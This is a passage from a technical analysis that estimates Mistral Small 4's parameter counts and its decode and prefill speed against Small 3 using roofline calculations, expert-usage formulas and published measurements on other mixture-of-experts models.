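Mistral AI's announcement gives 6 billion active parameters, which matches the rounded count for the layers, with or without the output layer. Including both the embedding and output tables, which together add 1.07 billion parameters, brings the count to 6.63 billion. This is close to the model card's 6.5 billion, though it would normally round to 6.6. It is too low to match the announcement's 8 billion "including embedding and output layers", which would require at least 7.5 billion before rounding.

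Mistral's use of the same phrase for a later model doesn't explain the gap. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces Mistral Large 4's figures of 49 billion active parameters, or 52 billion with embeddings and output layers. Raschka lists a vocabulary of 204,800 tokens for that model. If two tables of that length hold 3 billion parameters, each vector has about 7,300 numbers, which is reasonable for a model of its size. So in Mistral Large 4, the extra 3 billion parameters seem to be the embeddings and output layers, as the phrase implies.

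A counting mistake could explain all three of Mistral's figures for Small 4's active parameters (6, 6.5 and 8 billion). If someone counted the shared expert twice, each layer would appear to have six active experts instead of five. The layers would then have 6.46 billion active parameters, which rounds to both 6 and 6.5 billion, and adding the vocabulary tables would give 7.54 billion, which rounds to 8. A real sixth expert is unlikely, because a second shared expert would raise the language model's total to 119.9 billion parameters, more than the 119.4 billion listed for the entire model including its image encoder. Counting the vocabulary tables twice would also give about 8 billion (7.71), but it fits the other figures less well. Mistral has confirmed neither explanation. Small 4 is very sparse on any of these counts, since even 8 billion is a third of Small 3's parameters.

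### Mistral's other mixture-of-experts models

Small 4 is the first MoE model in the Small line, but Mistral had been building such models since 2023. Hugging Face's *Mixtral* gives 11 December 2023 as the date Mixtral 8x7B was added to the company's model library. A larger model, Mixtral 8x22B, followed and also uses two experts out of eight. Ollama lists its dimensions as 56 layers, a width of 6,144 and an inner width of 16,384. The counting method above gives it 140.6 billion parameters in total and 39.2 billion active.

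| Model | Routed experts per token | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 8 | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion | 28% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 2 of 8 | 140.6 billion | 39.2 billion | 28% |
| Small 4 | 4 of 128 | 119.4 billion | 6.6 billion | 5.6% |
| Large 4 | Probably 4 of 128 | 1 trillion | 52 billion | 5.2% |

(The active counts in the table include the embedding and output layers.)

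Mixtral 8x22B is the most useful comparison because its total size is similar. Small 4 stores 15 percent fewer parameters but uses about a sixth as many for each token. Small 4's KV cache is also a tenth the size of Mixtral's, which holds 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers each in every layer, for a total of 229 KB per token.

Mistral Large 3 came between the Mixtral models and Small 4. One participant in *Mistral 3 large*, a discussion among users of llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, describes Large 3 as essentially the DeepSeek V3 architecture with image support. This informal assessment fits NVIDIA's description of Small 4's attention as a variant of DeepSeek V3's. Mistral seems to have used this style of design in its largest model first and then in a small one.

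Large 4, released in October 2026, activates almost the same share of its parameters as Small 4. Its parameter counts are consistent with 4 of 128 routed experts plus a shared one. If so, the 948 billion inactive parameters belong to the 124 unused experts in each layer, and each expert accounts for about 7.6 billion parameters across all layers. The five active experts then use 38 billion of the 49 billion active parameters. That leaves 11 billion for attention, or about 150 million in each of the 72 layers, which is plausible, but the counts would also fit 8 of 256 smaller experts.

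Large 4 differs more clearly from Small 4 in its attention. Raschka notes that Large 4 attends only to the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens, which limits the work in long texts. Small 4 has no such step, so the server must read the cached summaries of all earlier tokens for each new one.

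## What calculation predicts about speed

The parameter counts and cache sizes of the two models set a lower limit on the time each one needs for a token. The method for finding this limit is the roofline model. A chip can fetch only so many bytes from its memory per second and do only so many arithmetic operations per second, so a step takes at least as long as the slower of these two jobs:

$$T_{step} \ge \max\left(\frac{\text{bytes read}}{\text{memory bandwidth}},\ \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak arithmetic rate}}\right)$$

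The formula uses the larger time rather than the sum because a chip can fetch the next weights while it multiplies the current ones. A program with no overlap would need the sum, which is at most twice as long, according to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, an online textbook written at Google DeepMind.

The examples below use NVIDIA's H200, one of the GPUs that Mistral lists as test hardware. NVIDIA lists its memory bandwidth as 4.8 TB per second and its peak FP8 speed as 3,958 trillion operations per second. The FP8 figure assumes that half the weights are zeros in a fixed pattern, which is unrelated to the mixture-of-experts design. Without those zeros, the peak is 1,979 trillion.

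The calculations assume that both models handle only text, that every weight takes one byte (FP8), and that the chip reads each weight it needs once per step and runs at its full rated speed. Small 3's dimensions came from a fine-tuned copy of the model, but NVIDIA's page on the original, *mistral-small-24b-instruct*, lists the same layer count, widths and number of key-value heads.

### One request at a time

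To write one token for a single request, Small 4 has to read about 6.1 billion weights and Small 3 about 22.9 billion, not counting the embedding tables. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so one H200 needs at least these times:

| Model | Weights read | Reading time | Arithmetic time | Upper limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small 3 | 22.9 GB | 4.77 ms | 0.023 ms | 210 tokens per second |
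| Small 4 | 6.1 GB | 1.27 ms | 0.006 ms | 790 tokens per second |

Reading from memory takes about 200 times as long as the arithmetic, so memory bandwidth limits the speed of both models. The ratio of their reading times is 3.8 on any chip, because the bandwidth cancels out. According to vLLM, Small 4's output layer is in BF16. If both models' output layers are in BF16, the ratio falls to about 3.6.

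The H100, the H200's predecessor, reads 3.35 TB per second. The same calculation gives a limit of 146 tokens per second for Small 3 in FP8 on one H100. Mistral's figure of 150 tokens per second is slightly above that, so Mistral must have used a faster chip, more than one GPU, a more compact number format or speculative decoding.

A 40 percent cut in completion time requires a speedup of only 1.67, which leaves a lot of room for overhead. If overhead added 4 ms per token to the time each model takes to read its weights, Small 3 would take 8.8 ms per token and Small 4 would take 5.3 ms, which is 40 percent less. Small 4 could therefore spend three times as long on overhead as on reading its weights and still meet the claim.

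Several things use up this room. One is that small matrix operations don't use all of a GPU's memory bandwidth. In *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models*, Ranjan, Teru and colleagues (2026) profiled two models on an H100 with one request at a time. In Qwen3-30B, whose experts take only 4.5 MB each, the expert computations reached 45 to 49 percent of peak bandwidth and the attention computations 22 to 25 percent. In Mixtral, which has much larger experts, the figures were 79 and 62 percent.

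An expert in Small 4 takes 25 MB, between the sizes for Qwen3-30B and Mixtral. If we pessimistically assume that Small 4 has the efficiency of Qwen3-30B, that Small 3 has that of Mixtral, and that both read their output layers at 79 percent, the speedup drops from 3.8 to about 2.0, still above 1.67.

Communication between GPUs also takes time. With tensor parallelism, the GPUs normally combine their partial results twice in every layer, or 72 times per token for Small 4 and 80 times for Small 3. If each exchange takes 10 microseconds (an invented but reasonable figure), then on two H200s Small 3 would spend 2.4 ms reading weights and 0.8 ms communicating, while Small 4 would spend 0.6 ms reading and 0.7 ms communicating. Small 4 would be about 2.4 times as fast. Adding more GPUs reduces the reading time but not the number of exchanges, so the speedup shrinks.

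Work outside the experts also limits the speedup. *Uncovering Intra-Expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Execution* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that routed experts took only about 45 percent of an MoE model's total running time on an H200. The rest went to attention, other parts of the model and the serving software, which schedules requests and picks the output tokens. Even if the experts had taken no time, that model would have been only 1.8 times as fast. At small batch sizes, the fixed time needed to start each GPU operation also matters.

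Routing probably adds little computing time. *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (Alfarizy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sparse model ran 10 to 31 percent slower than a dense one of similar active size on a laptop and a small NVIDIA board. On the board, however, routing took less than 9 percent of the expert layers' computing time.

### How many experts a batch needs

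Small 4's advantage in reading weights shrinks quickly when a server handles several requests together, because eight tokens may need up to eight times as many experts as one token.

The expected number of different experts follows from the chance that no token picks a given expert. If the router uses all 128 experts equally often, a token picks a given one with probability 4/128, or 1/32, and misses it with probability 31/32. If tokens choose independently, all $B$ tokens in a batch miss it with probability $(31/32)^B$. The expected number of experts that at least one token uses is therefore

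$$U(B) = 128 \left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{4}{128}\right)^B\right)$$

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) derived the general form of this rule in *MoESD* and found that it matched counts from two MoE models well. The formula doesn't require a single token's four choices to be independent of each other, so it applies even if Small 4's router restricts each token to one group of experts, as long as all experts are chosen equally often overall.

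Each expert a batch uses adds 0.906 billion weights across the 36 layers. The parts every token needs (attention, the routers, the shared experts and the output layer) add 2.47 billion whatever the batch size.

| Tokens in the batch | Different experts per layer | Weights read (billions) | Compared with Small 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 6.1 | 0.27 times |
| 4 | 15.3 | 16.3 | 0.71 times |
| 8 | 28.7 | 28.5 | 1.2 times |
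| 32 | 81.7 | 76.5 | 3.3 times |
| 128 | 125.8 | 116.4 | 5.1 times |

With six tokens, Small 4 reads 22.6 billion weights, just under Small 3's 22.9 billion. With seven, it reads 25.6 billion. So when it serves about seven or more requests at a time, Small 4 reads more weights per decode step than Small 3, and at 128 it reads nearly the whole model. If decoding time depended only on reading weights, Small 4 would be slower over a wide range of ordinary batch sizes.

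Measurements on other models support treating an expert layer's time as roughly proportional to the number of experts it fetches. Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, describe the time of a layer as

$$T_{layer} = b \cdot U + a \cdot B \cdot k$$

where $b$ is the time to fetch one expert, $a$ is the time to run one token through it and $k$ is the number of experts per token. At moderate batch sizes the first term is much larger, because once an expert's weights are on the chip, another token costs almost nothing. They confirmed the nearly linear relationship on Qwen3-30B. *BASE* (2026) also found it in three architectures, where a straight line explained at least 99.6 percent of the variation in decode time between 4 and 32 experts.

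### Tokens that choose the same experts

In practice, a batch usually needs fewer experts than the formula predicts, because real routing is neither uniform nor independent. The router sends more tokens to some experts than to others, so tokens share experts more often. It also tends to send related tokens to the same experts.

Ranjan and colleagues measured the second effect for neighbouring tokens in the same text. In models with many small experts, adjacent tokens shared 20 to 45 percent of their experts. Four consecutive tokens in Qwen3-30B used 19.5 different experts per layer, compared with the 29.1 predicted for uniform, independent routing. Accounting for expert popularity lowered the prediction only to 26.9, and the rest of the difference came from the similarity of neighbouring tokens.

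This matters most for speculative decoding, where the large model checks several consecutive tokens together. vLLM's guide sets Small 4's drafting model to propose three tokens, so the large model processes four positions per request. The formula gives 15.3 experts for four positions, which means reading 16.3 billion weights, 2.7 times as many as for one token. If Small 4's tokens share experts as much as Qwen3-30B's do, the model uses about 10 experts and reads 11.7 billion weights, 1.9 times as many as for one token. Drafting speeds up generation only if the large model accepts enough of the drafted tokens to make up for reading the extra weights.

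A normal decode batch, by contrast, has one token from each request, and tokens from unrelated requests should share far fewer experts than neighbouring words do. Even if they overlapped just as much, and the batch used a third fewer experts than the formula predicts, Small 4 would start to read more than Small 3 at only about ten tokens instead of seven.

Some evidence also suggests that the formula's estimates can be too low. *XShare* (2026) reports that batches of 32 and 64 tokens used 62 and 95 percent of all the experts in a model. In the formula, a ratio of chosen to total experts that gives 62 percent at 32 tokens gives only 86 percent at 64. For Small 4, the formula gives 64 and 87 percent. These are reasonable estimates, but nobody seems to have published measured counts for Small 4.

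### When arithmetic becomes the limit

In a dense model, every token in the batch uses every weight the chip fetches. On an H200 with FP8 weights and arithmetic, the time for the arithmetic catches up with the time for reading at

$$B^* = \frac{1{,}979 \times 10^{12}}{2 \times 4.8 \times 10^{12}} \approx 206 \text{ tokens}$$

The 2 in the denominator accounts for one multiplication and one addition per weight. *How To Scale Your Model* gets 298 tokens for an H100 in BF16. FP8 gives nearly the same answer on that chip because it halves the bytes per weight and doubles the arithmetic rate. *Inference Arithmetic* gets 295 for FP8 hardware with 6.7 TB per second of bandwidth.

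Each expert in Small 4 receives one token in 32 on average. A batch of 206 tokens therefore gives each expert about six, and the chip spends nearly all its time fetching weights. Giving each expert 206 tokens requires a batch 32 times as large, or about 6,600 tokens on an H200. The equivalent batch on an H100 is about 9,500 tokens. Reiner Pope, a co-author of the textbook, gave the same rule in a lecture for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that the batch must exceed about 300 tokens times the ratio of total to active experts. Oncescu and colleagues use a lower threshold of 100 to 200 operations per byte and get about 1,600 tokens for Qwen3, which uses one in 16 of its experts. Their method would give 3,200 or more for Small 4.

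The factor of 32 applies only to the routed experts. Every token also uses the shared expert, attention and the output layer, so Small 4's total weights are only about 19 times those it uses per token. On an H200, all the reading in a step would take as long as all the arithmetic when the step processes about 4,000 tokens.

Decode rarely gets near such numbers. vLLM's guide limits its suggested setup to 128 requests at a time, which gives each expert four tokens per step. In Park and colleagues' serving tests, most steps had between 1 and 256 tokens. Spreading the experts over many GPUs can enlarge the batch, because each expert then receives tokens from the whole group's requests. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) argues that this can raise the experts' ratio of arithmetic to memory reading to that of dense layers.

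Prefill reaches the point where arithmetic limits speed much more easily, because every token of every prompt counts towards the batch. vLLM's suggested setup allows up to 16,384 tokens in a step. Two prompts of 8,192 tokens fill the step and give each expert 512 tokens on average. That is enough to make arithmetic the limit, and Small 4 needs only a quarter as much of it for the parameters.

The attention part of the arithmetic hardly shrinks. Both models have 32 heads that compare keys of 128 numbers and add up values of 128 numbers, so the work per layer is the same during prefill. Small 4 saves only a tenth of it, by having 36 layers instead of 40. This part also grows with the square of the prompt length. The next table gives the shortest possible prefill time for one prompt on one H200, if the parameters use FP8 arithmetic and attention uses BF16, which runs at half the rate:

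| Prompt length | Small 3 | Small 4 | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 23 ms | 25 ms | 0.9 |
| 8,192 tokens | 206 ms | 66 ms | 3.1 |
| 32,768 tokens | 1.09 s | 0.50 s | 2.2 |
| 131,072 tokens | 8.6 s | 5.9 s | 1.5 |

In the first row, with 1,024 tokens, Small 4 needs 6 ms for arithmetic but 25 ms to fetch nearly all of its 118 GB of weights. A single prompt has to be about 3,700 tokens long before arithmetic takes longer than fetching the weights. A server can also reach that total by grouping several shorter prompts. In the last row, attention accounts for most of the computation, and the sparse experts do little to reduce it.

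The 40 percent claim remains plausible for a single request despite these prefill times, because decode usually takes longer. With a 1,024-token prompt and a 512-token answer, the minimum completion times are about 2.5 seconds for Small 3 and 0.7 seconds for Small 4, a speedup of 3.7. With a 131,072-token prompt and the same answer length, the minimums are about 13.4 and 6.8 seconds. That is still a speedup of 2.0, although overhead could bring it below 1.67.

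### Decoding 128 long requests

A throughput calculation must also include the KV cache, because each decode step reads the cached data of every request in progress. In this example, a server with two H200s, which together read 9.6 TB per second, has 128 requests in progress, each with 8,192 tokens so far. The weights are in FP8 and the cache is in BF16, so each token takes 164 KB of cache in Small 3 and 23 KB in Small 4. The example assumes that routing is uniform and independent, that the two GPUs share all the reading equally, and that they lose no time communicating.

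| Per decode step | Small 3 | Small 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights read | 22.9 GB | 116.4 GB |
| Cache read | 171.8 GB | 24.2 GB |
| Total | 194.7 GB | 140.6 GB |
| Shortest possible time | 20.3 ms | 14.6 ms |

Small 4 decodes about 1.4 times as fast as Small 3 in this example, entirely because its cache is smaller. With Small 3's cache, it would read 288 GB per step and be slower than Small 3. Small 3 would read only 47 GB per step if it had Small 4's cache, and would be faster than Small 4. The sparse experts slow decoding at this batch size because together they take up far more memory than Small 3's dense blocks.

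Memory still limits speed in this example, although Small 4's attention does more arithmetic per byte of cache. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* puts the increase from MLA at more than a hundredfold over ordinary attention. For Small 4, the model's dimensions give about 58 operations per byte, compared with 4 for Small 3 and 1 for a model whose heads all have their own keys and values. An H200 in BF16 can do about 206 operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so fetching Small 4's cache still takes longer than the arithmetic.

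Which model decodes faster depends on the length of the texts. With 128 requests in progress, Small 4 reads 93.5 GB more weights per step than Small 3, but its cache is smaller by a total of 18 MB for each token of text per request. The two amounts are equal at about 5,200 tokens per request, and Small 3 decodes faster when texts are shorter. Storing the cache in FP8 would halve both models' caches and move the break-even point to about 10,400 tokens.

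Assuming that the cache splits evenly favors Small 4. Tensor parallelism normally divides the attention heads between the GPUs. Small 3's eight key-value heads can be split evenly, but all of Small 4's heads use the same compressed summaries, so each GPU may have to keep and read a full copy. In that case, a step takes 17.2 ms instead of 14.6 ms, and Small 4's advantage drops from 1.4 to about 1.2 times. A server can avoid the duplication by assigning each request's attention to one GPU.

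### How the gain could reach three times

A server also has to process the prompts. Suppose each of the 128 requests has a prompt of 8,192 tokens. On two H200s, prefill takes at least 103 ms per request for Small 3 and 33 ms for Small 4. Each decode step serves 128 requests at once, so a request's share of it is 0.158 ms for Small 3 and 0.114 ms for Small 4. Adding prefill and decode gives the highest possible number of requests per second (the calculation ignores the growth of the cache while the model writes its answer):

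| Tokens in the answer | Small 3 | Small 4 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.4 per second | 22.5 per second | 2.7 times |
| 500 | 5.5 per second | 11.1 per second | 2.0 times |
| 2,000 | 2.4 per second | 3.8 per second | 1.6 times |

With short answers, most of the work is prefill, where the sparse experts save a lot of arithmetic. As answers get longer, the gain falls towards 1.4 times, the figure for decode alone. The gain can't quite reach three times at any of these lengths if both servers handle 128 requests at a time.

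However, the smaller cache would let Small 4 process many more requests at once. With 384 in progress, it would read 118.4 GB of weights and 72.5 GB of cache per step, or 190.9 GB in total. That is slightly less than Small 3 reads for 128 requests, so each step would serve three times as many requests in about the same time. Including prefill, the gain would be about 3.1 times for all three answer lengths. Small 3 couldn't gain as much from adding requests, because the two GPUs have room for fewer than 200 of this length, and going from 128 to 190 would raise its decode speed by only about 4 percent. If each GPU had to read a full copy of Small 4's cache, the gain with 500-token answers would be about 2.7 times.

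A threefold gain is therefore possible in principle, with the sparse experts contributing mainly in prefill. In decode, the gain would come from the compressed cache, which reduces the data read per request and makes room for the larger batch. These figures are limits rather than forecasts because they assume perfect use of the hardware. *How To Scale Your Model* reports that NVIDIA's H100 and B200 usually reach only 80 to 85 percent of their rated arithmetic speed. Losses that affect both models equally would not change the ratios, but losses from small expert matrices and uneven routing would mainly affect Small 4.

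Shorter requests make the threefold claim harder to meet. The throughput test in SGLang's guide uses 1,024-token prompts, 512-token answers and up to 100 requests in progress. On two H200s with both models in FP8, the roofline limits are about 28 requests per second for Small 3 and 15 for Small 4. Small 4 would be about half as fast because it would have to fetch nearly all of its experts at every step, and the caches would be too small for compression to help much. With 1,000 requests in progress on each server, Small 4 would be about 2.2 times as fast as Small 3. Running both models through SGLang's test would check the prediction.

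## Controlled experiments on other sparse models

Only measurements show how far real systems fall short of the roofline limits. In 2026, researchers published several experiments that change one feature of a sparse model, or of its workload, and keep most of the rest fixed. The experiments used other models, so their ratios and trends are a better guide to Small 4 than their times in milliseconds.

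### How many experts a layer has

Mitra (2026), in *Cross-Platform Fused MoE Dispatch in Triton*, timed one MoE layer on an A100, an older NVIDIA data-centre GPU, with 512 tokens in the batch. Mitra wrote the kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU, in a language called Triton. Between 8 and 128 experts, the layer's arithmetic rate fell from 111.5 to 11.7 trillion operations per second (TFLOPS):

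| Experts | Chosen per token | Inner width of an expert | Measured TFLOPS | Average tokens per expert | Memory limit in TFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 14,336 | 111.5 | 128 | 261 |
| 16 | 2 | 8,192 | 70.0 | 64 | 130 |
| 32 | 4 | 4,096 | 61.2 | 64 | 130 |
| 64 | 4 | 2,560 | 10.3 | 32 | 65 |
| 128 | 8 | 2,048 | 11.7 | 32 | 65 |
| 256 | 8 | 2,048 | 7.8 | 16 | 33 |

The last two columns are calculated from Mitra's settings. An A100 reads 2.04 TB per second, so with 16-bit weights the memory limit in TFLOPS is about twice the number of tokens per expert.

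As the number of experts grows, the number chosen per token also rises from 2 to 8, the experts get narrower, and the 128-expert layer does only 57 percent as much arithmetic per token as the 8-expert one. The layers with 16 and 128 experts are a fairer comparison because both do the same amount of arithmetic per token (if the token vectors are equally long). From 16 to 128 experts, the rate falls by a factor of six. Memory explains a factor of two, since each expert receives half as many tokens, and the remaining factor of three must come from the kernels.

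Even that factor is uncertain. In another of Mitra's tests, a layer with 64 experts, four of them chosen per token, and the same inner width of 2,560 took 3.58 ms to process 512 tokens, or about 31 TFLOPS. This is three times the rate in the table.

With 512 tokens in a batch, each of Small 4's experts would receive an average of 16 tokens, the same number as in the table's last row. A low arithmetic rate is therefore unavoidable for Small 4 at such batch sizes. The further loss from the kernels may not apply to Small 4, because production servers use different kernels.

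In *DOT-MoE*, Bamba, Chavan and colleagues (2026) tested the kernels in vLLM. Their method turns a dense model into a sparse one by cutting its feed-forward blocks into experts. They compared versions with 8, 16, 74 and 148 experts, and in each version a token used a quarter of the block. All four versions had about the same throughput at every batch size they plotted. They explain that vLLM sorts the tokens by expert and processes all the experts in a few large operations, instead of starting a separate one for each expert.

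The two results are compatible. The share of experts that a batch uses depends on the fraction each token uses, and Bamba and colleagues held that fraction at a quarter. With uniform, independent routing, 16 tokens would then use 99 percent of the weights whether the block has 8 experts or 148. In Small 4, where each token uses one expert in 32, the same batch would use about 40 percent. So having 128 experts doesn't necessarily slow Small 4 down, at least in vLLM, but the test doesn't cover a model that uses such a small fraction of its experts per token.

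Having fewer experts doesn't reliably make a model faster either. *LExI* (2025) describes tests on H100s with vLLM in which removing whole experts barely sped up models with few active experts, such as Mixtral. In models with more active experts, throughput sometimes rose and sometimes fell, because the load on the remaining experts became uneven.

### How many experts each token uses

JetBrains faced the same design choice as Mistral when it built Mellum 2, a coding model with 12 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active. In *Mellum 2*, Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) fixed the number of experts at 64 and varied how many each token used. Latency was about 1.5 times lower with 2 experts than with 8, but quality was worse, and they chose 8.

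Using a quarter as many experts saved only a third of the time. If each token takes a fixed amount of time plus an equal amount for each expert, the fixed part must equal the time for ten experts. Going from eight experts to four would then save 22 percent.

Kim, Soro and Hwang (2026), in *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, measured exactly that saving on a different model. They took Qwen3-30B, which has 128 experts per layer and normally uses eight per token, and lowered the number without retraining. They served it with vLLM on one RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU with 96 GB of memory. The times below are for ordinary chat prompts, with about 30 requests in progress (throughput multiplied by time per token). The scores are an average over eight tests of knowledge and common sense, and the result on MATH, a set of mathematics problems:

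| Experts per token | Time per token | Knowledge | Knowledge, corrected | MATH | MATH, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 33.2 ms | 74.4% | | 68.2% | |
| 4 | 26.0 ms | 66.5% | 72.2% | 38.0% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 20.1 ms | 42.0% | 65.2% | 0.0% | 42.6% |

The times are consistent with each different expert adding to the time a batch takes. For 30 tokens, the distinct-experts formula gives about 110 experts per layer when each token uses eight and 48 when each uses two. Dividing the 13.1 ms saving by the difference gives about 0.21 ms per expert. For the same model and type of GPU, with a batch of 16, the straight-line fit in *BASE* gives 0.28 ms per expert plus a fixed 8.1 ms. The two estimates are close, given that real routing isn't uniform. An expert in Small 4 has more than five times as many parameters as one in Qwen3-30B, so in the same number format each one should add more time,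 and choosing few of them should save more.

The "corrected" columns show why quality falls so sharply. The weights of the chosen experts always add up to one, and the experts' outputs mostly point in unrelated directions, so averaging fewer of them cancels out less and gives a larger result. Later layers then receive vectors on a different scale from those in training, and their routers pick different experts. Kim and colleagues corrected this by adjusting each number in the layer's output to have the same average and spread as with eight experts. At four experts, the correction recovered almost 90 percent of the loss on MATH and barely reduced speed.

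Most of the damage at four experts therefore came from running the model in a way it wasn't trained for. Mistral presumably trained Small 4 with four experts per token, so it shouldn't have this mismatch, and the uncorrected scores greatly overstate how much Mistral's choice hurt quality. They are more relevant to anyone considering running the released model with two experts per token to make it faster. Mellum 2 is closer to Mistral's decision, because its developers seem to have compared models trained with different numbers of active experts. However, Kojic and colleagues publish no scores for that comparison, and they cite earlier work suggesting that high sparsity hurts small models in particular. Small 4 has ten times as many parameters as Mellum 2. Only Mistral could test whether Small 4 would have been noticeably better with eight experts per token.

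A server can also limit the experts for the whole batch instead of for each token. One method, BASE, estimates how much each expert contributes to the current batch, fetches only the most important ones, and redirects tokens to experts already fetched. On Qwen3-30B this raised throughput by 60 percent and lowered the average score over eight benchmarks by no more than 0.4 points. This suggests that many of the experts fetched for a batch add little to the answers. Small 4 might benefit too, but someone would first have to fit the method's predictors to its experts.

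*MoE-Inference-Bench* (2025) found a much smaller effect. Raising the number of active experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite from 1 to 32 on an H100 cut throughput by 5 to 8 percent at batch sizes of 1 and 16, and by 15 to 20 percent at 64 and 128. Fixed overhead probably took up most of the time in those runs. If so, having few active experts makes little difference to a sparse model's speed unless the serving software has low overhead.

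### A sparse model against a dense one

None of these tests includes a dense model, which is what Mistral's claims are about. Alfarizy and colleagues, whose measurements of routing time appear above, compared the sparse model OLMoE with three dense ones. OLMoE uses 8 of 64 experts per token and has 6.9 billion parameters, 1.3 billion of them active. They ran all four models in llama.cpp with the same 4-bit format on an Apple laptop with an M2 Pro chip and on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA board with 8 GB of memory. Each speed is an average over 45 runs:

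| Model | File size | M2 Pro | Jetson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (dense) | 0.81 GB | 127.4 tokens/s | 33.4 tokens/s |
| OLMoE (sparse) | 4.21 GB | 114.5 tokens/s | 22.9 tokens/s |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (dense) | 0.99 GB | 88.0 tokens/s | 24.6 tokens/s |
| Gemma-2-2B (dense) | 1.71 GB | 59.9 tokens/s | 15.4 tokens/s |

If OLMoE's bytes are spread evenly over its parameters, it reads about 0.79 GB per token, almost the same as Llama. A perfectly efficient sparse model would therefore match Llama's speed, so the shortfall of 10 percent on the laptop and 31 percent on the Jetson must come from something other than the amount of data read.

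Gemma is a better stand-in for Small 3 because it has fewer total parameters than OLMoE but uses more per token. Based on bytes read, OLMoE should be about 2.2 times as fast as Gemma, but it was 1.9 times as fast on the laptop and 1.5 times as fast on the Jetson. The test didn't include a dense model with a file as large as OLMoE's. Such a model would presumably have been even slower than Gemma.

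Alfarizy and colleagues conclude that on hardware limited by memory bandwidth, the resources needed to run a model depend on its total parameters, not its active ones. Their speed figures don't support so strong a claim. If speed depended on total size, OLMoE would have been less than half as fast as Gemma. But OLMoE's total size probably made its result on the Jetson worse. The model filled the board's entire 8 GB of memory, and the system had to compress some of the data to make it fit. OLMoE also used 2.1 times as much energy per token as Llama on that board.

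If Small 4 lost the same 10 to 31 percent, its theoretical 3.8-fold advantage over Small 3 for a single request would shrink to between 2.6-fold and 3.4-fold, still well above the 1.67-fold advantage needed for Mistral's latency claim. But a laptop chip takes far longer to fetch weights than a data-centre GPU, so fixed delays are a smaller part of the laptop's total time.

Kojic and colleagues compared Mellum 2 with the dense Qwen2.5-7B on a faster chip, a single H100, using vLLM, FP8 weights, prompts averaging 2,304 tokens and answers averaging 256. With one request at a time, Mellum 2 wrote 192 tokens per second and the dense model 193. This was partly by design, because JetBrains made Mellum 2 as large as it could while matching the dense model's speed. The result still shows that a model can use a third as many parameters per token as another without writing any faster.

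The same numbers allow a rough estimate for Small 4. Both models took about 5.2 ms per token. At the H100's full memory bandwidth, reading the weights would take 0.7 ms for Mellum 2 and 2.3 ms for Qwen2.5-7B, which leaves about 4.5 ms of other time for the sparse model and 2.9 ms for the dense one. Adding these amounts to the reading times of the two Mistral models gives:

| Model | Reading weights on an H100 | Other time, from the Mellum 2 test | Total per token |
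|---|---|---|---|
| Small 3 | 6.8 ms | 2.9 ms | 9.7 ms |
| Small 4 | 1.8 ms | 4.5 ms | 6.3 ms |

Small 4 would take about 36 percent less time per token, close to the 40 percent Mistral claims. This match is weak evidence because the estimate doesn't account for the fact that Small 4 in FP8 doesn't fit on one H100. It also assumes that the other time doesn't depend on model size, although both Mistral models have more layers than Mellum 2. Still, the estimate suggests that overhead could easily reduce a theoretical speedup of 3.8 times to about 1.6 times.

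Under heavy load, Mellum 2 completed 20.2 requests per second, 21 percent more than Qwen2.5-7B's 16.7. That gain is weak evidence about Small 4's throughput. Mellum 2 has only about 1.6 times as many total parameters as Qwen2.5-7B, so a large batch can't make it fetch many more than the dense model does. Small 4 has five times as many as Small 3, so a large batch could make it fetch far more than Small 3 does.

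Another JetBrains finding is more relevant to Mistral's threefold claim. Kojic and colleagues report that the number of key-value heads, which determines the size of the KV cache, affected throughput under heavy load more than anything else. Qwen2.5-7B, with four such heads, had about the same throughput as JetBrains's earlier 4-billion-parameter model, which had eight. The effect was negligible with one request at a time. This agrees with the calculation that any large gain in Small 4's decode throughput would have to come from its compressed cache.

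### The same model under different loads

Among the sparse models tested, Qwen3.5-122B resembles Small 4 most closely. It has 122 billion parameters in total and 10 billion active. Each token uses a shared expert and 8 of 256 routed experts, and 8 in 256 is the same fraction as 4 in 128. Park and colleagues served it with vLLM on four H200s and sent it prompts from real chats at three average rates. They ran these tests as a baseline for a method of their own. All the figures are medians:

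| Requests arriving per second | Time to first token | Time per token | Completion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 ms | 7.6 ms | 1.2 s |
| 4 | 49 ms | 12.9 ms | 2.0 s |
| 16 | 101 ms | 25.3 ms | 4.2 s |

When the load rose sixteenfold, each token took 3.3 times as long. Multiplying each arrival rate by its completion time gives very roughly 1, 8 and 67 requests in progress. According to the distinct-experts formula, batches of these sizes need about 3, 22 and 88 percent of the routed experts. The time per token grew far less than the number of experts fetched, which again suggests that a large part of that time does not depend on how many experts are fetched. On two AMD MI350X GPUs, the time per token rose from 16.6 to 44.0 ms, a factor of about 2.7.

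Small 4 should follow a similar curve, because its batches need the same share of experts. A speed measured with one user would then greatly overstate the speed on a busy server. Small 3 should slow down less over this range, because it fetches the same weights at any batch size. Park and colleagues didn't test a dense model, so their results don't establish at what load Small 3 would catch up with Small 4. Their times in milliseconds don't transfer to Small 4, because Qwen3.5-122B has more active parameters than Small 4 and ran on more GPUs than vLLM's guide suggests for Small 4.

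### Dividing the experts among GPUs

The figures above are for tensor parallelism, in which every GPU holds a slice of every expert and works on every token. In expert parallelism, each GPU holds a different set of whole experts. The server sends each token's vector to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts, then collects the outputs.

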